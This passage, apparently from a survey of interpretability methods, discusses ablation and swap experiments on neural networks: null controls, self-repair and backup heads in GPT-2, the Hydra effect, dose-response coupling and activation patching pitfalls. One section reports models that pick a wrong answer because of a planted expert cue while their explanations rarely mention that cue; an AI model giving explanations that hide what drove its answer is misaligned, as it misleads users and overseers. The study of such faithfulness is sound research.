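A fixed margin is easy to meet when deletions do little damage. In MambaVision-B, the average deletion does 0.11 points of damage and the average null does 0.07. The content effect passes the test even though the null reproduces only about two-thirds of the damage. A robot-control study, *Making two action heads agree* (2026), avoids this problem by dividing each effect by the relevant total before testing it. On that scale, the smallest supported margin is about 13% of the average damage for MambaVision-T and about 55% for MambaVision-B, so the evidence for equivalence is much better in the smaller network, MambaVision-T.

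Kousar and Zia make a similar adjustment block by block. If d is the damage from deleting a block, their content share is

R = √(ΣC² / Σd²)

with a correction that subtracts sampling noise from C². It is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. By this measure, MambaVision-T (0.20) is close to Swin-T (0.24), and MambaVision-S (0.42) is above it. The figure for MambaVision-B is too noisy to interpret, since noise alone would produce about 0.32 before the correction.

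DeiT-Small still stands out at 0.91, but most of that comes from its first layer, where the null did seven times as much damage as the deletion. Because C is squared, such a layer counts the same way as one where the deletion did more damage. Without that layer, the share would be about 0.46, close to MambaVision-S's. MambaVision therefore differs from the other networks mainly in how little damage removing any one block does.

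The near-equality also depends on the metric and the images. Most blocks of MambaVision-T show small but significant content effects on the probability of the correct class, though in the last attention block the effect reverses, and the null lowers the probability more than the deletion does. The rank of the correct class among the 1,000 options barely differs between deletion and null, so Kousar and Zia interpret the probability effects as shifts in confidence. When they added random noise to 10,000 images, deleting the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than its null, compared with a difference of 0.08 on clean images.

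### Deleting a whole group of blocks

Kousar and Zia deleted all of MambaVision's Mamba blocks at once and, separately, all its attention blocks. Across the three model sizes, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from single deletions. The small effects of single deletions therefore do not show that MambaVision hardly needs these blocks.

Large disturbances can compound even if their content doesn't matter, so a group deletion needs a group null. The simplest version shuffles the entries of each block's change in a separate random order. But this destroys any alignment between the changes, which affects the size of their sum. Six changes of length 1 add up to a vector of length 6 if they point the same way, but only √6 ≈ 2.4 if they are perpendicular. A second group null therefore uses the same random order for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the angles between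 their changes.

The table gives the accuracy lost in MambaVision-T, in percentage points.

| Blocks | Sum of single deletions | Real group deletion | Null with separate orders | Null with a shared order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

Alignment accounts for some of the extra damage, since the shared order does more harm than separate ones. But deleting the attention blocks still does 12.8 points more damage than the aligned null, and deleting the Mamba blocks does 2.1 points more. The same holds in the two larger networks. Matching only the number of deleted layers would be a much weaker test. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed 18 of the 24 layers in a small language model, and accuracy was almost equally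 low whether the layers were chosen or random.

Overlapping information in the blocks would explain the gap. A group null leaves every block's output in the stream, so later layers can still use it, while the real deletion removes all the copies at once. The OR gate with two copies of the plural behaves the same way. These experiments don't show whether the copies already existed or whether the remaining blocks changed their output to compensate, as backup attention heads do in GPT-2. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting GPT-2's main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times the damage of the separate deletions combined.

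Pairs of blocks give weaker evidence of shared content. For nine of the 66 pairs in MambaVision-T, deleting directions from both blocks together did significantly more damage than deleting them separately, and all nine pairs joined blocks of the same type. For the four strongest pairs, the aligned null reproduced most of the extra damage. Only the pair formed by the first two attention blocks of the third stage clearly exceeded the null, by 0.84 points.

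That pair includes the block whose deletion did the most damage. Deleting that block alone mostly measured how sensitive the stream is at that point, so the result is poor evidence of what the block computes. But the null doesn't show that the block does nothing useful either, because deleting the group it belongs to causes a drop of over 20 points.

Mamba's "selection" mechanism shows the same pattern. A Mamba block computes the settings of its running summary from the image, so what it keeps varies with the input. Kousar and Zia fixed these settings at their averages. Doing this in any one block lowered the score by at most 0.23 points, which alone would have made selection look almost irrelevant, but doing it in all six lowered the score by 1.14 points. Letting the settings vary by position but not by image lowered it by 0.79 points, about a fifth of the drop from deleting the Mamba blocks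 entirely.

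## When the network makes up for a deletion

Deleting all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by about seven times the sum of the drops from deleting each block alone. Deleting one component can therefore badly understate how much a network uses it. In language models, this happens for at least four reasons. Suppose a researcher deletes a component that adds 1.0 to the model's score for the right answer.

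- The network may hold a redundant copy of the same information and need only one of the two, like the OR gate for plural subjects. The score then stays the same.
- A later component may compute the information again from what remains, for example by looking back at the prompt. It might add 0.7 that it would not otherwise have added.
- A later component may have been opposing the deleted one. If it normally responds to the 1.0 by subtracting 0.7, deletion removes both numbers, and the score falls by only 0.3.
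- The deletion may shorten the activation. A transformer divides its final activation by a measure of its length, so a shorter activation means a smaller divisor, and everything that remains counts for more.

Recomputation, released opposition and rescaling are all forms of self-repair, while a redundant copy can hide a deletion without anything later changing.

### Direct and total effect

The score in this example is a logit, the number a model gives each token before it turns these numbers into probabilities. The final activation is the sum of the modules' outputs. To compute a token's logit, the model divides this sum by a normalization factor and takes the dot product of the result with that token's vector. If a researcher fixes the normalization factor, the logit is a sum with one term per module.

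McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this to separate two effects of changing a component from its original value z to a new value z'. Let Y be the output:

total effect = Y(z', everything later responds) − Y(z)

direct effect = Y(z', everything else keeps its original value) − Y(z)

An ordinary deletion measures the total effect. In the example with an opposing component, the direct effect is −1.0 and the total effect is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* as the total effect minus the direct effect, which is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7 in this example.

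The direct effect can understate a component's importance. If an early component matters only because later ones use its output, its direct effect is close to zero while its total effect is large. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in early attention layers. A component at an earlier token position can't have a direct effect on the next token, because its information has to pass through an attention module first.

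### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first noticed self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John). The difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, which had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Three attention heads seemed to do most of the final step. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

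They then deleted all three heads at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the identity of the name but keeps the information that a name belongs there. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When they searched again for heads with a direct effect on the answer, they found new ones and labelled the eight strongest "backup" heads. Before the deletion, four of these already looked much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied John. So some of the backup came from heads that were close to redundant copies, and some came from heads that had to change what they did.

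Two other heads in the circuit normally push the right name's logit down, and a weaker push from them probably also helped make up for the deletion. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), McDougall and colleagues later showed that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever token the model currently predicts. Deleting the name movers leaves such a head with less to suppress.

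Some evidence also supports recomputation. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names in the intact model, on a broader range of text. When they fed these heads the activation that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started moving names in this task too. One explanation is that an early head copies the names and also signals that the copying is done. Deleting that head would remove the signal but leave the names available for a later head to copy. The experiment isn't a clean test of this, because giving a later head an earlier activation amounts to deleting every module in between.

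The circuit was still incomplete after the backup heads were added. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by deleting the same heads from it and from the full model and comparing the results. The results were close for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They say this disproves the guess, but it shows only that dropout isn't necessary for compensation. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

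They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they deleted one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output at the last token with its output from each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then compared every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the deletion.

In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", deleting one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the deletion they lowered it less. For deletions at early layers, changes in attention made up a larger share of the compensation, while at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLP layers.

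Compensation was also most regular at layer 23. A straight-line fit between the deleted layer's direct effect and the later compensation accounted for 92% of the variance across prompts. Around the middle of the network, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a direct effect of −1.0 would appear in an ordinary deletion as about −0.3.

McGrath and colleagues also give two toy networks that show why an unchanged output is hard to interpret. Both have the output y = x + f, where x normally equals an input u. In the first, f = −x. If u is 5, the output is 5 − 5 = 0, and deleting x gives 0 + 0 = 0. In the second, f is 0 while x is intact and equals u once x is deleted, so the output is 5 + 0 = 5 before the deletion and 0 + 5 = 5 after it. The deletion has no total effect in either network, even though the output carries information about u only in the second.

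### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests, and deleting a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ran models from several families on ordinary training text, about a million tokens for most models, and deleted single attention heads. To delete a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. Since a head does little on most tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

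Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none. On others, later changes more than made up for the loss, so deleting a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the result of deleting the head. The researchers concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and identified two that contribute.

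The first is normalization. Let S be the normalization factor before the deletion and S' the factor after it. If D is the direct effect, calculated with the original factor, the new logit is (S/S')(logit + D), so

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × D

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the deleted head contributed 0.5 of that, and S/S' is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other module has changed its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S' was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement was output from other text, 99% when it was an average, and 100% when it was zeros.

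Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this a rough indication, and elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure also depends on measuring a single logit. In the example, a rival token with a logit of 14 rises to 14.28, so the right token's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.51, compared with 0.50 without rescaling. Normalization restores more than half of the lost logit but almost none of the lost lead, so it can't be the main reason GPT-2 kept 95% of its logit difference without its name movers.

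The second mechanism is released opposition, which they traced to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons subtract from the logit that a head has raised, and subtract less once the head is deleted. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. This figure may overstate the compensation, because it relies on picking the largest of 11,008 changes after the fact, and other neurons' changes partly cancel that one. The neurons that compensate also differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

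### Deletion as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, later components were already opposing the deleted part at a fixed rate, and deleting it ends that opposition rather than switching them on. A single deletion can't test this because it shows only two states of the network. A component that switches on after a failure could look the same as one that responds in proportion to the change, so they varied the strength of the intervention.

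In their task, the model judges whether a factual statement is true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the claimed fact, with one true and one false. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the incorrect ones. They kept only pairs where the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

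In each of four models, researchers found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that accounts for much of the verdict. Each neuron has one activation value and writes along a fixed direction. Replacing the core's activation values with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin, summed over true and false statements. On average, the models still favoured the correct verdict.

For a statement x and its partner x', let a(x) and a(x') be the core neuron's activations. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a(x') − a(x) the difference between them. A dose λ sets the core to

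a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = +1 the core has its usual value, at λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and doesn't distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. Solving for λ gives the dose for any installed value v:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

This formula places ordinary deletions on the same scale. Suppose the core's activation is 6 on one true statement and 2 on its false partner. On another pair, the values are 6.5 and 5.5, and the dataset average is 4.5.

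| Value installed on the true statement | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | +1 | +1 |
| The pair's midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The dataset average (4.5) | +0.25 | −3 |
| Zero | −2 | −12 |

Mean deletion leaves a quarter of the true-or-false signal in the first pair and strongly reverses it in the second. Zero deletion reverses it in both. Neither method simply removes the signal, and later components would respond very differently to what looks like the same intervention.

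### Measuring a component inside the altered network

To see how a later component responds to the dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another. For a later direction r, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on statement x with the core set to dose λ, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run it on the partner x' with the core moved by the mirror-image amount, to m + (λ/2)Δ, and record the activation of r.
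3. Run it on x again with the core at dose λ, but give r the activation from step 2.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

The result, E(λ), is the margin that r contributes when the core is at that dose. r moves the network toward the correct verdict when E(λ) is positive and away from it when E(λ) is negative. Both runs on x use the same dose, so the loss caused by the core itself cancels.

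They propose that for doses between −1 and +1, this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what r contributes from information that doesn't come through the core. The slope γ is the core's influence through r. A direction is a relay if its slope is positive, because it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if its slope is negative, because its contribution falls as the core's signal grows.

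They tested 81 directions that come after the core in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. To test whether the responses were linear, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines predicted these new measurements with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. If a backup switched on only after the core had largely failed, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

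The 68 directions count as following the law because their slopes were reliable, which is a weaker test than a close fit to a line. With one constant for true and false statements together, the R² of individual directions ranges from 0.07 to 0.99. Separate constants for the two kinds of statement raise the median R² to between 0.82 and 0.91. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so they are better evidence against a sharp switch than against a gentle curve.

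### One counterweight in numbers

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398. The law gives these contributions to the margin:

| Dose λ | Constant part | Part due to the core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (untouched) | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 |
| 0 (no signal from the core) | −0.393 | 0 | −0.393 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.393 | +0.398 | +0.005 |

In the untouched model, this neuron works against the correct verdict, with measured contributions of −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones. Removing the core's signal halves this opposition, and swapping the signal brings it to about zero (measured at +0.02 and +0.05). The deletion raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, but the neuron still opposes the correct verdict at λ = 0, only less than before. Someone who ran only the deletion might mistake the rise for the neuron starting to support the correct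 verdict. E compares two statements, so if the neuron responds symmetrically, each statement's own margin regains about half of the 0.40 rise.

The line fails for larger doses. At λ = −7 it predicts +2.39, but the measured values were +1.44 and +1.73. Ordinary deletions, which substitute zero or an average, can also fall far outside the range where the line holds.

Not every counterweight opposes the verdict in the untouched model. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has own = +0.095 and γ = −0.093, which gives a total of +0.002 at λ = +1 and +0.095 at λ = 0. It seems to do nothing before the deletion and supports the verdict afterwards, as a backup component would. Under the law, the neuron has two influences that nearly cancel until the deletion removes one. But if a neuron gets the same information by another route and the core normally suppresses it, it could also be said to recompute what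 the deletion removed, so released opposition and recomputation are hard to tell apart in such cases.

The amount of compensation varies widely. When the core was swapped in Gemma, a single neuron accounted for 31% of the remaining margin on true statements and 22% on false ones. The corresponding neuron in Llama accounted for 1.7% on true statements.

### One mechanism or several

The two accounts of self-repair agree that released opposition contributes to it, but disagree about how much it explains. Rushing and Nanda illustrate it with a neuron that contributes −0.7x whenever an earlier component contributes x, which makes the neuron a counterweight with a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues can explain some of the variation between prompts, because the same deletion delivers a different dose to each pair of prompts. But they did not rerun the experiments on ordinary text, and it isn't clear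 how they could, because a dose requires a partner prompt with the opposite answer, which most sentences on the internet don't have.

Their claim that compensation is already present before the deletion also needs care. Deleting a direction doesn't change a trained network's weights, so every response is built in to some extent. The substantive finding is that these responses are roughly proportional to the lost signal. The weights provide some support for a fixed coupling. Later directions whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the same alignment predicts a direction's contribution in the untouched model about equally well, so it is not specific evidence of compensation.

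Normalization had little influence in their experiments. In three of the models, they calculated that it could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest counterweight. At larger doses, many counterweights also went from negative to positive, which normalization can't cause because it only multiplies a contribution by a positive factor. These results are compatible with the earlier estimate of 30% because deletion often shortens the activation, whereas a swap replaces one signal with another and need not shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend controlling for normalization in deletion experiments.

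The main evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at a single token. The study selected later directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies to that selection and not to the models in general. The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small provides a useful second case. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights, but the other three remain unexplained. The study makes a good case that proportional coupling causes much of the self-repair on the verdict task, but it doesn't rule out the other mechanisms.

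### Deleting just before the output

Making a deletion late enough in the network avoids self-repair, because no later components remain to compensate. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) does this with a tiny transformer trained on strings of brackets. The strings interleave several types of bracket, and each type must balance on its own. At every position, the model predicts which symbols may come next. A closing bracket is valid only if an opening bracket of its type is still unmatched, so the model needs some information about each type's depth, the number of brackets of that type still open.

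The model has one layer and activations of 64 numbers, and it learned the task perfectly. Singh trained a linear probe to read the depth of one bracket type from the model's final activations and took the main direction in the probe's weights. He then deleted increasing fractions of the activations' component along that direction and passed the result to the output layer without rerunning the transformer.

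Accuracy at individual positions fell, and the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly 0%. Deleting a random direction had no effect. The fall to nearly 0% is less severe than it sounds, because one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model that was right at 95% of positions would get only about 8% of 50-symbol strings entirely right. The control also matched only the number of directions deleted, so the random deletion may have changed the network's activations much less.

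No attention or MLP module follows the deletion in this design, which rules out recomputation and released opposition. Rescaling is also ruled out, because the output layer is only a linear map and a sigmoid, which squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. The total effect therefore equals the direct effect. A redundant copy in the same activation could still have protected the output, but the large drop shows that any such copy was not enough to prevent it. Elazar and colleagues' main BERT experiment had much the same advantage, because they edited the activation that leaves the last layer.

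The drawback is that the experiment tests only the output layer. Singh concludes that the representation is causally necessary for the model's internal computation, but none of the transformer's attention or MLP modules received the edited activation, so the experiment can't show how much they use the direction. He leaves deletion inside the network to future work. What the direction represents is also uncertain. The output layer only needs information about whether the depth is above zero, so the direction might represent "a closing bracket is allowed here" and still let a probe predict depth fairly well.

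### What a null result can show

If a deletion has little effect, and the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, the behaviour doesn't need that component on the inputs tested. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour then knows that deleting this component won't work, whatever the reason.

A small effect from deleting a component doesn't show that the untouched network makes no use of it. Compensation also means that a study must be able to detect smaller effects before an effect can be called negligible. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, a direct effect of 1.0 leaves a total effect of 0.3, which a study will miss if it can detect only effects above 0.5. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about this when the aim is to find a behaviour's main components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest and should still stand out after partial compensation,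 though moderately important ones are easier to miss.

Further experiments can narrow down why a deletion did little:

| Possible reason | Further experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | Delete the suspected copies together | Much more damage than the single deletions add up to, even with later components held at their original outputs |
| Recomputation | Look for the deleted information in later layers | A later component starts to carry it after the deletion |
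| Released opposition | Measure later components at several doses | Their opposition shrinks in proportion to the lost signal |
| Rescaling | Keep the normalization factor at its original value | The missing damage appears |

These checks can overlap, as they did for the neuron in layer 24 of Mistral. Clamping the deleted component through all later layers has the same limit as all-layer deletion, because the information may return along a different direction.

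Even a direct effect of zero doesn't show whether the network uses a direction. In the OR gate, the network uses both copies of the plural, but the direct effect, the total effect and the measured self-repair are all zero for each copy.

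## Deletion and replacement tried on the same component

Replacing information allows a more specific prediction than deleting it, because the new value should produce a particular new answer. Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information from BERT. A year later, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) reversed it instead, using a method called AlterRep.

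### Reversing a grammatical feature

The test sentences contain relative clauses, such as "the officers love" in "The skater the officers love ___ happy". BERT has to fill the gap with "is" or "are". The gap lies outside the relative clause, so the correct verb is "is", which agrees with "skater". If BERT treated the gap as part of the clause, it should favour "are", to agree with "officers".

They used INLP to find eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Let each direction w point towards "inside", and let h_N be the part of the activation perpendicular to all eight. AlterRep replaces the activation at the gap with one of these two and then runs the remaining layers as usual:

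h⁺ = h_N + 4 Σ |h·w| w (inside the clause)

h⁻ = h_N − 4 Σ |h·w| w (outside the clause)

If a component is −1, deletion sets it to 0, while AlterRep sets it to +4 or −4. The researchers chose the factor of 4 and report similar trends with other values.

Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb a probability of about 8%. Pushing the activation towards "inside" raised this by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest rise at layer 7 of 12. Pushing it towards "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, and the error bars overlapped, though it could not have fallen by more than about 8.

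The rise in errors is weak evidence by itself. The study compares only "is" and "are", so any edit that stopped BERT from identifying the subject would cause the same mistakes. The hypothesis about clauses also predicts which sentences the edit should not affect. The edit had no significant effect on sentences like "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", where both nouns are plural. This is a weak test, since BERT could fail to identify the subject and still predict "are". "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice" is a stronger test because it has a competing noun but no relative clause, so general damage to agreement should cause errors there too. The edit caused no significant change in sentences without relative clauses.

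Ravfogel and colleagues also made the same edit in ten random eight-dimensional subspaces, which produced very small changes that did not fit the predictions. This control matches only the rank of the learned subspace, so the random edits were probably smaller than the learned ones. The pattern across sentence types is better evidence than this control, because all the sentences received the learned edit.

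Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. Classifiers could detect relative clauses at every layer, but the edit had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

### Present value and difference

A swap and a deletion of the same component can give opposite verdicts even in a network with no self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simple model in which a network chooses between two answers by the sign of a sum:

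s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here αᵢ(x) is the strength of component i on input x, and βᵢ is the amount by which one unit of it moves the score. The term s₀(x) covers everything else. Take an input B with a negative score and a donor A with a positive one (the donor is the input that supplies the new value). Swapping component i from A into B shifts B's score by

βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)) = βᵢδᵢ

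Deleting the component shifts the score by −βᵢαᵢ(B). The swap measures how much the component differs between the two inputs, and the deletion measures its value on one of them, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

In both cases below, β is 1 and B's score starts at −1, so an edit flips the answer if it adds more than 1 to that score. Khemais gives the first case, and the second follows from the same formulas.

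| | Only the swap flips the answer | Only the deletion flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Component on B | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Component on A | +1 | −1 |
| Everything else on B | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Everything else on A | +1 | +2 |
| B's score after the swap | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B's score after the deletion | −0.5 | +0.5 |

In the first case, the component's push changes sign between the inputs, so the swap brings in a strong push towards the other answer. Deletion removes only a weak push, and the rest of the network keeps B's score negative. In the second case, the component pushes towards B's answer on both inputs. Deletion removes that push, but the swap replaces it with almost the same one, so the score changes little. A researcher who ran only the deletion would call the second component important, although it hardly distinguishes A from B.

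Mean deletion with the average of A and B shifts the score by βδ/2, the midpoint on Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale. This shift flips neither answer here.

The model assumes that later components don't react to an edit, which isn't true of real networks. In the model, swapping a component can have a strong effect while deleting it has a weak one, even though nothing compensates for the deletion. Researchers often attribute this pattern to self-repair, so the model provides a second possible explanation.

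Khemais tried both swapping and deletion on the first-layer MLP of a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker shows whether the key in the prompt is plain or must be unscrambled. Swapping the MLP's output between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases, though the test had only 20 pairs. When Khemais deleted the MLP by editing its weights, the network still answered 57% of scrambled prompts correctly. Nearly all its errors came from reading the scrambled key literally, and these errors and the correct answers together made up 99.3% of its responses. Deletion can therefore also show what information a component carries if the task has one natural wrong answer for the network to give instead.

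### Wrong content and missing content in factual recall

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare swaps and deletions on a common scale. They gave GPT-2 small factual prompts and edited the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token. The score Y is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For swaps, their index is

average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2 × variance of Y)

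The deletion index replaces Y_swap with the score after setting the layer's output to zero. The 2 sets the scale so that replacing each score with that of an unrelated prompt would give an index of 1. The swap-to-zero ratio is the swap index divided by the deletion index.

Zero deletion ranks the first MLP layer 9th of 24 layers, and two other standard measures rank it 11th and 13th, but Guo and colleagues' method ranks it first. The layer's swap-to-zero ratio is 2.31, and its swap index exceeds its deletion index by 0.103. These figures imply a swap index of about 0.18 and a deletion index of about 0.08, so a swap typically moves the score by 0.6 of its standard deviation and a deletion by 0.4.

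They interpret this as evidence that the layer carries content, since wrong content does more harm than no content. But Khemais's additive model predicts a ratio near 2 for many components. Suppose a component's contribution to the score has mean μ and variance σ² across prompts, and the donors are unrelated to the inputs. The average squared shift is 2σ² for a swap and σ² + μ² for a zero deletion, so

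ratio = 2σ² / (σ² + μ²)

The ratio is 2 if the contribution averages zero, 1 if μ² equals σ², and close to 0 if the contribution is almost constant. A ratio above 1 therefore means that the contribution varies a lot relative to its average, not necessarily that wrong content is especially harmful. The observed 2.31 is slightly above the additive model's maximum of 2, so later layers probably add to the effect.

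Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean deletion and again found a positive difference, 0.067. This is weaker support than it seems, because under the additive model, mean deletion's average squared shift is σ², always half the swap's.

In the main experiment, each donor came from the ten prompts most similar in score and in the size of each layer's direct contribution to the answer. Choosing donors this way gives better evidence about content because it avoids wildly different activations while letting the content vary. For example, when GPT-2 completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing the layer's output with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th.

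A second experiment fixed part of the content. It used 141 pairs of prompts for each kind of donor:

| Donor | Swap index, first MLP layer | Swap index, attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | little changed |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |

The first MLP layer is therefore sensitive mainly to the relation (such as "is owned by"), and attention layer 9 mainly to the subject. But the MLP layer may be responding to something simpler than the relation. Only one attention layer comes before it, so its output at the last token probably depends heavily on that token. In the Yahoo example, the swap replaced the layer's output for "by" with its output for "in". Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, which could explain why swaps between them did less harm. Comparing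 prompts that have different relations but end in the same word would help separate the two explanations.

The effect passes through later computation. When Guo and colleagues made the swap but held later attention and MLP outputs at that position to their original values, 82% of the squared change disappeared. The layer's role also depends on the task. When GPT-2 completed sentences about Mary and John, deleting the first MLP layer did more harm than swapping it, while swapping late attention layers did more harm than deleting them.

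### Erasing and replacing an expert's opinion

Eftekharizadeh applied erasure and replacement to the same direction to study how language models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a wrong option. With this cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The experiment tests whether the computation behind the explanation still responds to the cue.

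The procedure was as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of the question, once with the cue naming option X and once with it naming another wrong option, X'.
2. Use other questions to learn a direction for the change from X to X'.
3. Fix the model's answer at X and ask why it chose X.
4. Either erase the component along the direction or replace it with its value under the X' cue.
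5. Measure how far the probabilities for the first word of the explanation move towards those under the X' cue.

The erasure sets the component to zero, and the replacement uses a value that the model produced, so neither edit has a strength that a researcher could raise until an effect appears. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer by how well the direction predicted the cue, before looking at the effect of any edit.

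The claim that the explanation responds to the cue had to meet three conditions in the same run:

- The 95% interval for the effect excludes zero.
- A control direction reproduces less than half the effect, even at the upper end of its 95% interval.
- The control's own effect stays within 10% of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt.

The controls were a covariance-matched random direction and a shuffled-label direction. If a control direction might reproduce half the effect, the result does not count as evidence of a response to the cue, even if the effect clearly differs from zero.

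The table gives the effects as percentages of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Erase | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 (−0.29 to +0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to +0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 (−0.015 to +0.013) | +0.012 (+0.001 to +0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 (+0.22 to +0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to +0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06 (−0.13 to +0.01) | +0.047 (+0.020 to +0.075) |

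Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect. The effect was larger than that of erasing the covariance-matched direction in all three runs, but erasing the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it with an edit of similar size. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on having learned the right cue. Replacement had no detectable effect in this model. One explanation, based on Khemais's formulas, is that erasing a component with a large constant part can have an effect even when swapping it doesn't.

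Only Llama-3.2-1B met all three conditions, and only for replacement. Even there, the learned direction changed the activation about three times as much as the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as much as the covariance-matched one, and this larger edit could explain the larger effect.

All the effects are tiny, which may be partly due to the experiment's design. In the models whose layers the study names, the edit changes one token at layer 2 or 3, but the sentence about the expert remains in the prompt, so later layers can still read the cue from that sentence or any other redundant copy. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the explanation depends on one stored trace of the cue than of how much it depends on the cue overall.

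### A swap through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a successful swap can also mislead, because it can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The paper's toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

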